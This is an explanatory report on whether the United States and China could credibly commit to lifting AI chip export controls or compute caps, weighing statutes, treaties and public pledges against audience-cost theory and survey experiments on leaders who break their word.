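# Domestic ratification and audience costs as ways of binding leading AI powers to lift restrictions

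## Promises to lift AI restrictions later

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence across borders by refusing to sell other countries the specialised chips used to train and run large models, by keeping the models themselves at home, or by agreeing with other governments to cap the computing power anyone may use for training. Such arrangements are demanding for states that are behind in AI, which accept limits or inspections while the leading states keep their lead. To make the terms acceptable, the leading states can promise that the restrictions will end. A restriction's sunset is the date or condition at which it is due to end, and a sunset bargain is the exchange of restraint now for release later.

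Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield writes that exclusion need not be permanent, because members "can reassess" once a country complies. Under that wording, a country that complies gets a review but no right to the chips. Belfield accepts that critics may see the same unfair divide between states that they see in the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that could resent it.

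Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from an agreement that NATO members and China would sign to cap training compute, and recommends an initial period of five years followed by conditions that the parties agree on in the meantime. Finke rates a fixed sunset date high on verifiability, because anyone can tell when it has arrived, but low on accuracy, because the danger may remain. A condition such as progress in safety research tracks the danger better but leaves more room for argument. This matters to the state awaiting release because a leading state that lets the date pass without lifting restrictions has visibly broken its promise, whereas one that disputes whether a condition holds can delay for years and maintain that it is keeping its word.

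### Why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose a leading state promises to lift its chip controls in five years if a second state caps its AI development now. When the leader makes this offer, it wants to be believed and may be sincere, because the deal would bring it five years of lower risk and weaker competition. After five years, it has already received those benefits. Lifting the controls would then mostly help a competitor, so the leader would be tempted to delay for a year, and to delay again the year after.

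Economists call this kind of promise time-inconsistent, meaning that it is worth making today but whoever made it will prefer to break it when it falls due. Reneging means breaking the promise, here mostly by keeping a restriction after it was due to end.

Let *B* be what the leader gains from the second state's restraint over the five years, *K* what it gains by keeping its controls past the due date, and *C* what it would lose by reneging. When the promise falls due, the leader already has *B*, so it keeps its word only if *C* is greater than *K*. If the second state expects *K* to be larger, it will not sign, and the leader never gets *B*. A leader who wants the bargain therefore has a reason to raise *C*. Scholars of bargaining call this tying hands, and one proposed source of *C* is the audience cost, the domestic political penalty for making a public commitment and then breaking it.

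*K* can be negative. Chip controls reduce sales for the leading state's own exporters, and if those losses outweigh the strategic gain from delay, the state has little reason to break its promise. *K* is also unknown at the start. Finke expects states to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy fields, so a government could sign in good faith and find five years later that lifting the restrictions looks far more dangerous, or far more expensive, than it expected.

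Delays in lifting restrictions are especially harmful when the restrictions cover chips. Belfield notes that each generation of AI chips goes out of date within years or even months, so countries cannot usefully stockpile them and have to keep buying. Belfield considers this a strength of the proposed agreement, because the threat of exclusion stays effective. But it also makes a broken promise more harmful to the state that was relying on it. If the restrictions are lifted two years late, that state has missed two years of hardware, and its own threat to leave the agreement and race is weaker.

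Finke expects companies with money at stake to push hard to relax the restrictions, whatever the risk, and warns that others may spend resources on keeping an agreement in place after safe development has become possible. If lifting the restrictions depended on an absence of AI-related incidents, someone could even stage incidents to prevent it. Finke finds few material checks on these pressures. Unless signatories gain the technical means to halt each other's AI development, a great power's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if trade between states with and without advanced AI continues to benefit both sides, which Finke considers uncertain.

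Some American commentators would rather the United States made no such promise. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that it would be foolish for the country to "tie its own hands" with formally binding constraints on its AI industry. They say that states cheat on legal commitments when their security or prosperity is under threat, and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal governments. Their opinion essay cites no broken treaty in support, so the claim about cheating is better read as a prediction. However, *K* is largest when a state faces such a threat. If the claim is right, it applies to an American promise to lift chip controls as much as to a Chinese promise of restraint.

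### Statute, treaty and pledge

A government that wants others to believe its promise can write it into domestic law, ratify a treaty containing it, or have its leader pledge it in public. These methods differ in who would have to act for the promise to fail and who could object.

Passing a statute in the United States takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. How firmly a statute secures a promise to lift restrictions depends largely on how its sunset clause, the provision for ending them, is written. If the legal power to restrict expires on a set date, anyone who wants to break the promise has to get a new law through Congress, unless the president has similar powers under another statute. If the statute instead tells an official to lift the restriction once some condition holds, the official can break the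 promise by declining to certify the condition. Members of Congress who voted for the sunset can object, as can companies that had planned on the new sales. The foreign government waiting for the restriction to end has no vote and usually no part in the hearings.

Most American chip restrictions are regulations rather than statutes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the export controls on chips under powers that Congress has given it. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip abroad needs an export licence, which officials grant or deny case by case. Licensing makes reneging easy to hide, because an administration can announce that a destination is now eligible and then not act on the applications. It can also keep a strict rule in force while approving nearly every application.

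A treaty is a binding agreement between states under international law. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements that go through ratification, the domestic act by which a state consents to be bound. In the United States, this requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement is an international commitment that the president makes without that vote. Other states may consider it just as binding as a treaty, but fewer people at home have formally backed it.

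The two-thirds vote makes a treaty hard to enter, but the Constitution does not say who may withdraw from one, and presidents have in practice withdrawn without returning to the Senate. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a case that Finke reviews among the precedents for an AI agreement. A president can also stay in a treaty without complying with it. The other parties then have a legal complaint, and they can press it through diplomacy or suspend their own obligations in response. Senators who consented to the treaty may protest. American courts will help only if the treaty is of a kind they can enforce directly, and many are not.

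A public pledge is the least demanding commitment for everyone involved. A leader can make it alone and drop it alone, by announcing a change of mind or letting the date pass. Its force depends on whether voters, political opponents and the press would bother to object. A successor who never made the pledge may feel no embarrassment about breaking it. The United States produced a small example in late September 2026, when six technology companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A pledge between governments can also lack stated consequences.

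Governments can also combine these devices. A president might announce a sunset on the restrictions at a summit, submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and ask Congress for a statute to carry it out. Breaking the promise would then mean overcoming several sets of objectors instead of one.

### Why the United States and China

In late 2026, the promises of the United States and China would matter most. Finke, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. The United States is also central to the chip supply chain. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that hold its critical steps, and American export controls have relied on the cooperation of the other four.

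Washington is using that position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the most advanced chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States has also been recruiting allies for the same purpose. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean news report citing the Financial Times, describes a "San Francisco Declaration" in which Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates and others pledge to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors.

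So the restrictions are in place without a promise to end them. Bessent also said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Beijing may already be giving less weight to any future American offer to lift the restrictions. A country that expects to make its own chips by the time restrictions expire has less reason to make concessions now for an expiry date.

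China could also be the one making promises. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that China had put export controls on rare earths, the metals that many advanced industries need, in response to American tariffs in 2025, and that the two governments were still negotiating over supplies in September 2026. China is also building its own institutions. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July that 29 countries had signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai. If the United States and China agreed on a worldwide cap on training, smaller states would want to know when both meant to lift it.

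No such agreement looks close. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while President Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), includes no specific safety mechanism.

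### Where the evidence has to come from

As of early December 2026, no international AI agreement in force is known to combine a restriction with a binding sunset. The two leaders' agreements, including a channel for AI incidents and a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, do not limit chips or models, so there is no such limit to expire.

The nearest thing to binding international law on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which puts no ceiling on chips or training and so contains no such limit to lift. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, which signed under President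 Joe Biden. Signing alone does not bring the convention into force. Five signatories must ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose entries run to mid-June 2026, lists the European Union as having ratified in May, with no date of entry into force, and Canada, Israel and Japan as having only signed.

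The evidence therefore has to come from promises that resemble the sunset bargain, and from chip controls themselves. A case is useful if a government restricted foreigners, or promised them something in return for restraint, and if enough has happened since to judge how firmly the arrangement held. Seven cases come close enough. The nuclear powers' undertaking in the NPT to pursue disarmament tests a ratified treaty. Its structure is the most similar, since the other states gave up their weapons option first and have waited for the nuclear powers to fulfil their side. American export controls that outlived their original reasons test statute and the agency rules beneath it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which scheduled sanctions relief without a Senate vote, tests a president's commitment on its own. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, tests a commitment that rests only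 on regulation. Lobbying by chip makers is relevant to every device, because it shows whether a domestic constituency, a group inside the country that gains when the government keeps a promise to foreigners, will press for restrictions to be lifted. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, shows what legislators do when they consider putting chip restrictions into statute. China tests treaties and leaders' pledges in a state without competitive elections. Because the seven cases were chosen for their resemblance to the sunset bargain and their good documentation, they cannot show how often governments keep such promises. They probably also overrepresent failures, since less is written about restrictions that end quietly on schedule.

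## How audience costs are meant to work

### Giving up freedom to gain belief

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why a negotiator might gain by limiting their own choices. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and has no reason to believe that $16,000 is a final offer. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

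Governments do something similar when a statute fixes their negotiating position and the legislature will not meet in time to change it, or when leaders make public statements that stir up opinion against any concession. Schelling stressed that this works only if the other side can see both the commitment and what the government eventually does. Vague terms also weaken a commitment, because they leave room to reinterpret it. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies. Schelling thought the plan implausible because the agency had not set the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added anything.

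In an essay mostly about threats and firm offers, Schelling also discussed promises. He noted that the legal "right" to be sued helps companies borrow money, because lenders will deal with a company they can take to court. A foreign government waiting for export restrictions to end usually has no such court, and audience costs are a possible substitute.

### Fearon's crisis

The political scientist James Fearon formally modelled the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states are in a public dispute over a prize. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means holding out for longer. If either side attacks, war begins. If one leader backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that grows as the confrontation proceeds.

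*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the payoffs. A leader gains *v* by winning the prize, loses *w* by going to war, and loses *ct* by backing down at time *t*, where *c* measures how quickly the domestic audience's penalty for backing down grows. In an invented example, each leader would lose 12 by going to war, while the loss from backing down grows each week by 3 for leader 1 and by 1 for leader 2. After four weeks, backing down is as bad as war for leader 1, who from then on would rather fight. Leader 2 doesn't reach that point until week twelve. If both know this, leader 2 can see that leader 1 will be locked in long before leader 2 is, and that waiting only makes backing down worse, so leader 2 concedes at the start.

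In Fearon's full model, each leader knows their own cost of war but not the rival's. Leaders who dread war have reason to give way early, while audience costs are still low. So the longer a rival holds out in public, the more likely it is to be willing to fight, and each side learns something it could not have learned from private assurances. Fearon also found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He expected this to favour democracies, but scholars of autocracies dispute that.

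In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) contrasted tying hands, where the leader incurs a cost only by failing to follow through, with sinking costs, where the leader incurs the cost at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Sunk costs can show how much a leader cares, but they give the leader no further reason to follow through, because the money is gone either way. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilisation does both, since it costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds in a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. In Slantchev's model, unlike models with only one kind of cost, leaders can sometimes bluff successfully.

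### From threats to promises

A leader who has promised to lift chip controls faces a simpler choice than one in a crisis: whether *K*, the gain from keeping the controls, exceeds *C*, the cost of reneging. *C* can be split into the audience cost *A* and other losses *L*, such as foreign retaliation and lost trust abroad, so the leader keeps the promise if

*K* < *A* + *L*.

The foreign state also has to decide whether the promise is worth anything when the leader makes it. A leader who plans to break it may be just as willing to make it, because the foreign state's restraint, worth *B*, arrives first. Let *S* be the cost of making the promise at all, for instance the political effort of ratification. Compared with having no bargain and leaving the controls in place, promising and then reneging brings the leader *B* − (*A* + *L*) − *S*. The promise separates honest leaders from dishonest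 ones only if that sum is negative, which means

*B* < *A* + *L* + *S*.

An honest leader must still find the bargain worthwhile, so *B* must also exceed *K* + *S*. These conditions adapt political scientist Lisa Martin's model of states deciding whether to join international institutions (Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*).

The following numbers are illustrative. Restraint by the foreign state is worth 10 to either of two possible leaders. Reneging would bring an audience cost of 3 and other losses of 1. One leader cares about chip exports and would gain only 2 by keeping the controls, while the other cares mainly about military advantage and would gain 7.

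| | Trade-minded leader | Security-minded leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping the controls (*K*) | 2 | 7 |
| Choice when the promise falls due | Keeps it, since 2 < 4 | Breaks it, since 7 > 4 |
| Net result if promising costs nothing | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Net result if promising costs 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

If promising costs nothing, both leaders promise, and the foreign state cannot tell them apart. An up-front cost of 7 deters the security-minded leader but not the trade-minded one. A cost below 6 would deter neither, and a cost above 8 would deter both.

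If the penalty for reneging were 8 instead of 4, the security-minded leader would keep the promise too, and the foreign state would not need to know which leader it faced. Martin thinks that international institutions can rarely impose penalties that large. With a weaker penalty and no up-front cost, the foreign state cannot tell which leader it faces. If it would gain 4 from a kept promise and lose 6 from a broken one, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of facing an honest leader is above 60 per cent.

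The example also assumes that voters do not mind the leader keeping the promise. If lifting controls on a rival would lower the leader's public approval by 3, that loss cancels the audience cost of 3 and leaves only the other losses of 1. Even the trade-minded leader would then renege. The deterrent therefore depends on how much worse voters think of breaking the promise than of keeping it when it falls due.

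### Ratification as a signal

American presidents can usually avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, yet they sometimes choose treaties, which take longer. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that they choose treaties because the process is slow and difficult. A president who spends months winning the votes of two thirds of the Senate shows other governments an intention to comply. Martin's model predicts that presidents will use treaties for agreements that promise large benefits, since only those justify the effort.

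In the terms used above, this effort is mostly *S*. It can help a foreign state judge the president who makes the promise if the amount of effort falls in the right range, but nobody sets the difficulty of a Senate vote with that in mind. A president with a friendly Senate needs so little effort that it reveals little about them, while one with a hostile Senate may drop a treaty they would have honoured. The effort is also over by the time the promise is due, so ratification then gives a leader a reason to keep the promise only if it has also raised *A* or *L*, perhaps because senators who voted for the treaty would now object to a breach.

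Legal scholars disagree about how dependable treaties are. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, a commentary on this debate, contrasts Martin's view with that of Oona Hathaway, who doubts that treaties are more dependable than other agreements. Hathaway notes that Congress may never pass the legislation needed to give a treaty domestic effect, and argues that a president can withdraw unilaterally from a treaty more easily than from an agreement that Congress has approved by statute. If Hathaway is right, a president could spend great political effort ratifying a sunset promise and still leave a successor almost free to break it.

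### Negotiating at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the best-known account of how domestic approval shapes foreign bargains. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes each leader as playing at two tables. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table (Level I), and domestic groups decide whether to accept the result at the other (Level II). Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, to include the cooperation of a ministry, a trade union or the public as well as a Senate vote. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home.

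A small win-set helps a leader refuse demands. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes the leader more likely to promise something they cannot deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to the voluntary kind, in which a leader could keep the promise but prefers not to. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to abolish it. Audience costs do little to prevent involuntary defection, since the leader may want to comply but be unable to. They can even make voluntary defection easier to disguise, if a leader who has changed their mind can blame Congress.

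Putnam's main example resembles a sunset bargain. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese enacted their measures more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. They had no way to take the measures back, so Carter could have kept the benefit without freeing prices. Instead, in April 1979 he chose a gradual schedule that would bring prices to world levels by October 1981, later than promised and after the presidential election. Putnam concludes that the promise mattered because breaking it would have hurt Carter politically and diplomatically.

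However, Carter's key economic officials had already wanted a tougher energy policy, and Putnam finds that in each government a powerful minority already favoured what the other governments were asking for. The summit promise strengthened those officials in an argument they had been losing. The case is much weaker evidence that a promise can hold when nobody influential at home wants it kept.

### What the mechanism needs

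*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) sets out three conditions for threats to create audience costs: domestic groups can and will act together to punish the leader, they think backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and outsiders can see that punishment is possible. The same conditions apply to promises, along with two more that are easy to take for granted in a military crisis, where a leader's retreat is widely reported.

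- The audience has to notice the breach. This is hard with technical agreements. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, observe that citizens struggle to evaluate detailed nuclear negotiations even when the terms are public, and export thresholds for chips are no easier.
- It has to blame the leader. If an agency quietly refuses licences, or the leader persuades voters that the foreign state cheated first, the cost falls on someone else.
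- It has to care about consistency, at least enough to outweigh any pleasure it takes in the new policy.
- It has to be able to punish. This does not require an election. Fearon's list of historical audiences, which Weeks quotes, includes rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos as well as mass publics. Exporters who fund campaigns might do as well.
- The foreign state has to be able to see all this before it signs. A leader who faces severe punishment that foreigners know nothing about has tied their hands and gained no trust by it.

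### When larger costs do harm

Fearon thought that any leader would want to be able to create large audience costs. Özyurt shows that this depends on how the model treats resolve. Suppose some leaders are stubborn and will never back down, and the rest can imitate them. A leader whose audience costs rise quickly loses more from each extra week of confrontation, and so will keep waiting only if the rival seems quite likely to give way soon. In equilibrium, the rival does give way at a higher rate, so a rival who still holds out comes to look stubborn sooner. If leaders were fairly likely to be stubborn from the start, or the prize is small compared with the cost of war, the rival's reputation for stubbornness can outweigh the advantage that Fearon found, and the leader with the more sensitive audience does worse.

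Large audience costs can also trap leaders who would be better off retreating. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimate that these costs can grow so large that presidents would rather fight wars they will not win than back down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates each country's audience costs using a model of repeated disputes and finds that higher costs lead countries to start more conflicts.

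A promise to lift restrictions cannot start a war in this way, but it can also trap a leader. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than the parties expected, a leader facing a very large penalty for breaking the promise might have to release chips that both governments would by then prefer to hold back. A leader who foresees this may refuse to promise anything. Martin cites George Downs and David Rocke's argument that states should enforce international agreements somewhat weakly, because harsh penalties would drive members out when circumstances changed.

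### Why voters would punish

The theory also has to explain why voters would punish a leader whose broken word may have served them well. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reports that some scholars expect no punishment, because voters understand bluffing or care only about results, and that others think voters might reward a leader for trying. Fearon answered that citizens who could write the leader's contract in advance would include a penalty for backing down, because it would make the leader's threats more believable. Kenneth Schultz replied that anyone who has played poker knows bluffing is sometimes the right move.

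Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, worked out which penalties citizens would choose for their leaders. In their model, a leader who privately knows the country's chances in a war can accept the status quo or demand more, and the foreign state then makes an offer or fights. The foreign state makes better offers when it believes that only leaders with good chances make demands, so leaders with poor chances are tempted to make them too. Under the citizens' best rule, a leader who starts a crisis and backs down is always less likely to stay in office than one who never started it. Whether the rule should also treat backing down more harshly than fighting depends on the status quo and how damaging war would be. If war would do little damage, citizens do better to favour a leader who backs down, because leaders are more willing to fight than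 citizens are. If war would be very damaging, citizens should punish backing down, which strengthens the leader's bargaining position so much that war never happens.

So voters can have good reason to want such a rule even if they do not value consistency for its own sake. But the model assumes that they commit to it beforehand. In a sunset bargain, voters would face much the same temptation as their leader. By the time the promise falls due, they too have benefited from the foreign state's restraint, and if keeping the controls serves the country, they gain nothing from that bargain by punishing the leader for keeping them. Their remaining reason to punish, which Weeks draws from earlier work, is that breaking a promise damages the country's credibility in later negotiations, and replacing the leader may restore it.

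## What studies find about leaders who break their word

Political scientists have mostly used survey experiments to study whether voters punish leaders who break commitments. Researchers describe an invented event to a large group of people, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. Real events are harder to use because leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will usually avoid situations where they might have to.

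### The standard experiment

In 2004, Tomz ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults. He published the results in 2007, and many later researchers have adapted his design. Participants read that one country had invaded another, and that the American president had either stayed out of the conflict or made a threat and not carried it out. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions, so only the president's conduct differed. Tomz also randomly varied the background, including the invader's military strength, motives and form of government, so that the result would not depend on one unusual crisis.

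Of the participants who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that the president stayed out. Tomz uses this gap of 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22, as his measure of the audience cost. In other experiments, he found that the audience cost rose with the level of military escalation. Trager and Vavreck found that a president loses less approval by backing down from a vague threat than from a specific one. If promises work the same way, a leader would lose more approval by ignoring a fixed sunset date than by ignoring a loosely worded condition.

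Audience costs can restrain leaders only if leaders expect them. In 2006, Tomz and three Stanford students put nearly the same scenario to 47 British members of parliament and asked how most voters would react. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. The groups were small, and the 44-point gap is not comparable with the 16 points among American voters, because the MPs were predicting what most voters would think. Still, many of the MPs clearly expected an empty threat to be unpopular, though they were less sure that backing down is riskier for democratic leaders than for dictators. Asked which would be more likely to lose power after doing so, 46 per cent chose the democratic leader and 32 per cent the dictator.

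### What respondents object to

The standard experiment on audience costs compares a president who makes an empty threat with one who stays out. The first president has been inconsistent but has also threatened force, and people may disapprove of either. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for threatening force, which they call a "belligerence cost", by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. They conclude that the standard experiment may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that reactions depend on who the leader's supporters are. Liberals, for example, care less about inconsistency than conservatives do.

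A promise to lift export controls threatens nobody, but voters who see it as a concession to a rival may dislike it from the start.

Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, summarises experiments run with Nicholas Sambanis and argues that much of the apparent penalty for inconsistency is a judgement of competence, meaning the ability to get the result the public wants or expects. Participants in the standard experiment have to guess why the president acted as described. They may assume that a president who backed down misjudged the enemy, and that one who stayed out had a good reason. When Nomikos and Sambanis told participants whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, the measured audience cost changed. They attribute a 28 per cent drop in approval to perceived incompetence, far more than they attribute to inconsistency.

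Nomikos and Sambanis also asked Americans to judge foreign leaders who made empty threats. The participants disapproved of those leaders too, which would be unexpected if Americans punished empty threats only to protect their own country's reputation. Nomikos concludes that people dislike inconsistency in any politician.

Tomz's participants explained their answers differently. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, report that 72 per cent of them based their disapproval on the president's saying one thing and doing another. The figure is still 61 per cent without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. People can be wrong about why they disapprove of something, so these answers do not refute Nomikos. If Nomikos is right, a leader who keeps chip controls past their end date has little to fear from voters who think the controls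 are working, because those voters will not see the decision as a failure.

### Promises to stay out of a war

Most of this research concerns threats, but Levy and colleagues also studied a president who promises not to act and then acts. That is closer to the position of a government that promises to stop restricting exports and then keeps restricting them. One of their examples is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in March 1861 that there would be no invasion of the southern states and by the end of June was planning an attack in Virginia.

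In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants were younger, better educated and more often male than the American population, but the results were similar for men and women, and for more and less educated people. Everyone read about an invasion like the one in Tomz's experiment. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops, and later either sent troops or did not. The table gives the percentage of each group that approved.

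| | No troops sent | Troops sent |
|---|---|---|
| President had promised to stay out | 51 | 41 |
| President had threatened to send troops | 29 | 53 |

Levy and colleagues compare approval of presidents who took the same action. Among presidents who sent no troops, approval was 22 points lower for those who had threatened to send them. Among presidents who sent troops, it was 12 points lower for those who had promised to stay out. By this measure, breaking a promise to stay out lowers approval about half as much as failing to carry out a threat.

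A leader who must soon keep or break a promise would instead compare the approval for each choice. For the president who promised to stay out, 51 per cent of participants approved when he kept the promise and 41 per cent when he broke it, a difference of 10 points. This difference reflects participants' views on sending troops as well as on broken promises. Voters' views on chip exports would affect a decision about export controls in the same way.

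Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why breaking the promise had a smaller audience cost. Participants were 8 points more likely to assume that new information had reached a president who broke a promise to stay out than one who backed down from a threat. They may also have understood the promise to mean that the United States would stay out for the time being, whereas the threat had an exact trigger. A promise with a fixed end date would leave less room for that reading, so breaking it might have a larger audience cost, but the experiment did not test this.

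The broken promise raised by more than 30 percentage points the share of participants who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises, about as much as the empty threat did. But it raised the share who called the president incompetent by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for the empty threat. So people can recognise that a broken promise has hurt their country's credibility and still be fairly lenient towards the leader who broke it.

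The modest penalty for broken promises may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. The president again lost support for making empty threats, but participants supported a president who broke a promise to stay out no less than one who behaved consistently. American attitudes may have changed in the seven years between the experiments, or the original estimate, which had an uncertainty range of 4 to 19 points, may have been too high. The finding that did not replicate is the one closest to a broken promise to lift restrictions. Neither experiment matches that case closely, since no foreign state gives anything up in exchange for the president's promise. Levy and colleagues note that the promise is addressed at least as much to the American public as to anyone abroad.

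### New information as an excuse

A government that kept its chip controls past the end date would probably cite new information, perhaps that recent AI models were more dangerous than expected or that the other side was cheating. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this kind of excuse for empty threats in *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (2012). According to Levy and colleagues, 33 per cent of participants in that study approved of a president who never got involved, and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that backing down for this reason hurt the president's approval.

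Levy and colleagues tested the same excuse for both kinds of broken commitment. Some participants read that the president had new information suggesting that changing policy was in the country's interests, and that military experts agreed. With this excuse, approval of the president who backed down from a threat rose from 29 to 65 per cent, above the 51 per cent for the president who had stayed out from the start. Approval of the president who broke a promise to stay out rose from 41 to 51 per cent, the same as for the president who kept that promise.

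In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, with the intelligence reducing it slightly more.

Nobody in these scenarios disputes the president's account. In a real argument over chip controls, exporters, opposition politicians and the foreign government could all say that the new information was weak or invented. Their case would be harder to make if the evidence was secret, as evidence about AI capabilities and foreign compliance often would be. The parties could make the excuse harder to use by agreeing in advance on who would decide whether new information justified an extension. These experiments don't show how voters would respond to a leader who overruled such a body.

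### Agreements on trade and climate

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment on trade policy with participants from Mechanical Turk, found that whether a leader was breaking an international agreement mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade. Those who firmly supported or opposed protection reacted to the policy itself and gave little weight to the agreement. For chip exports, this would mean that a promise has little influence on committed hawks or free traders. It could influence people with no firm opinion, but they are also less likely to be following the issue.

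Experiments on climate policy have found larger effects. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target for reducing emissions and includes no penalty for missing it. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave. Some participants imagined that the government joined in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent within ten years. Others imagined that it refused to join and made no pledge. All then chose between pairs of policies. A 25 per cent cut would cost the average household $32 a month, and a 10 per cent cut $10.

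| Percentage who preferred | Without a pledge | With a 25 per cent pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A 25 per cent cut to no action | 64 | 78 |
| A 25 per cent cut to a 10 per cent cut | 36 | 65 |
| A 10 per cent cut to no action | 74 | 75 |

The pledge increased support for the policy that would honour it, by 14 points when the alternative was doing nothing and by 29 points when the alternative was the cheaper cut. It did not affect the choice between two policies that would both break it. The pledge raised support for the 25 per cent cut over no action from 46 to 66 per cent among Republicans and from 76 to 86 per cent among Democrats.

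Tingley and Tomz told some randomly chosen participants that the agreement had no legal or economic penalties, and this did not change their answers. So a pledge may influence voters even if nobody can enforce it. The participants did not compare the pledge with a statute or a ratified treaty, so the study doesn't show whether either would influence voters more.

These results are the most encouraging for a promise to lift restrictions, but the conditions were favourable. Participants who read about the pledge also saw whether each policy would honour or violate it, a clear reminder that voters rarely get. Even without a pledge, most participants preferred a large cut in emissions to no action, whereas lifting chip controls would benefit a competitor and might begin with much less support.

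In a second experiment, Tingley and Tomz asked 1,574 people about the same 25 per cent cut at other prices. The result depended heavily on how many people supported the cut without a pledge. At $64 a month, the pledge raised the share who preferred the 25 per cent cut to the 10 per cent cut from 27 to 63 per cent. At $128 a month, it raised the share from 19 to 45 per cent, a large gain that still left most people in favour of breaking the pledge.

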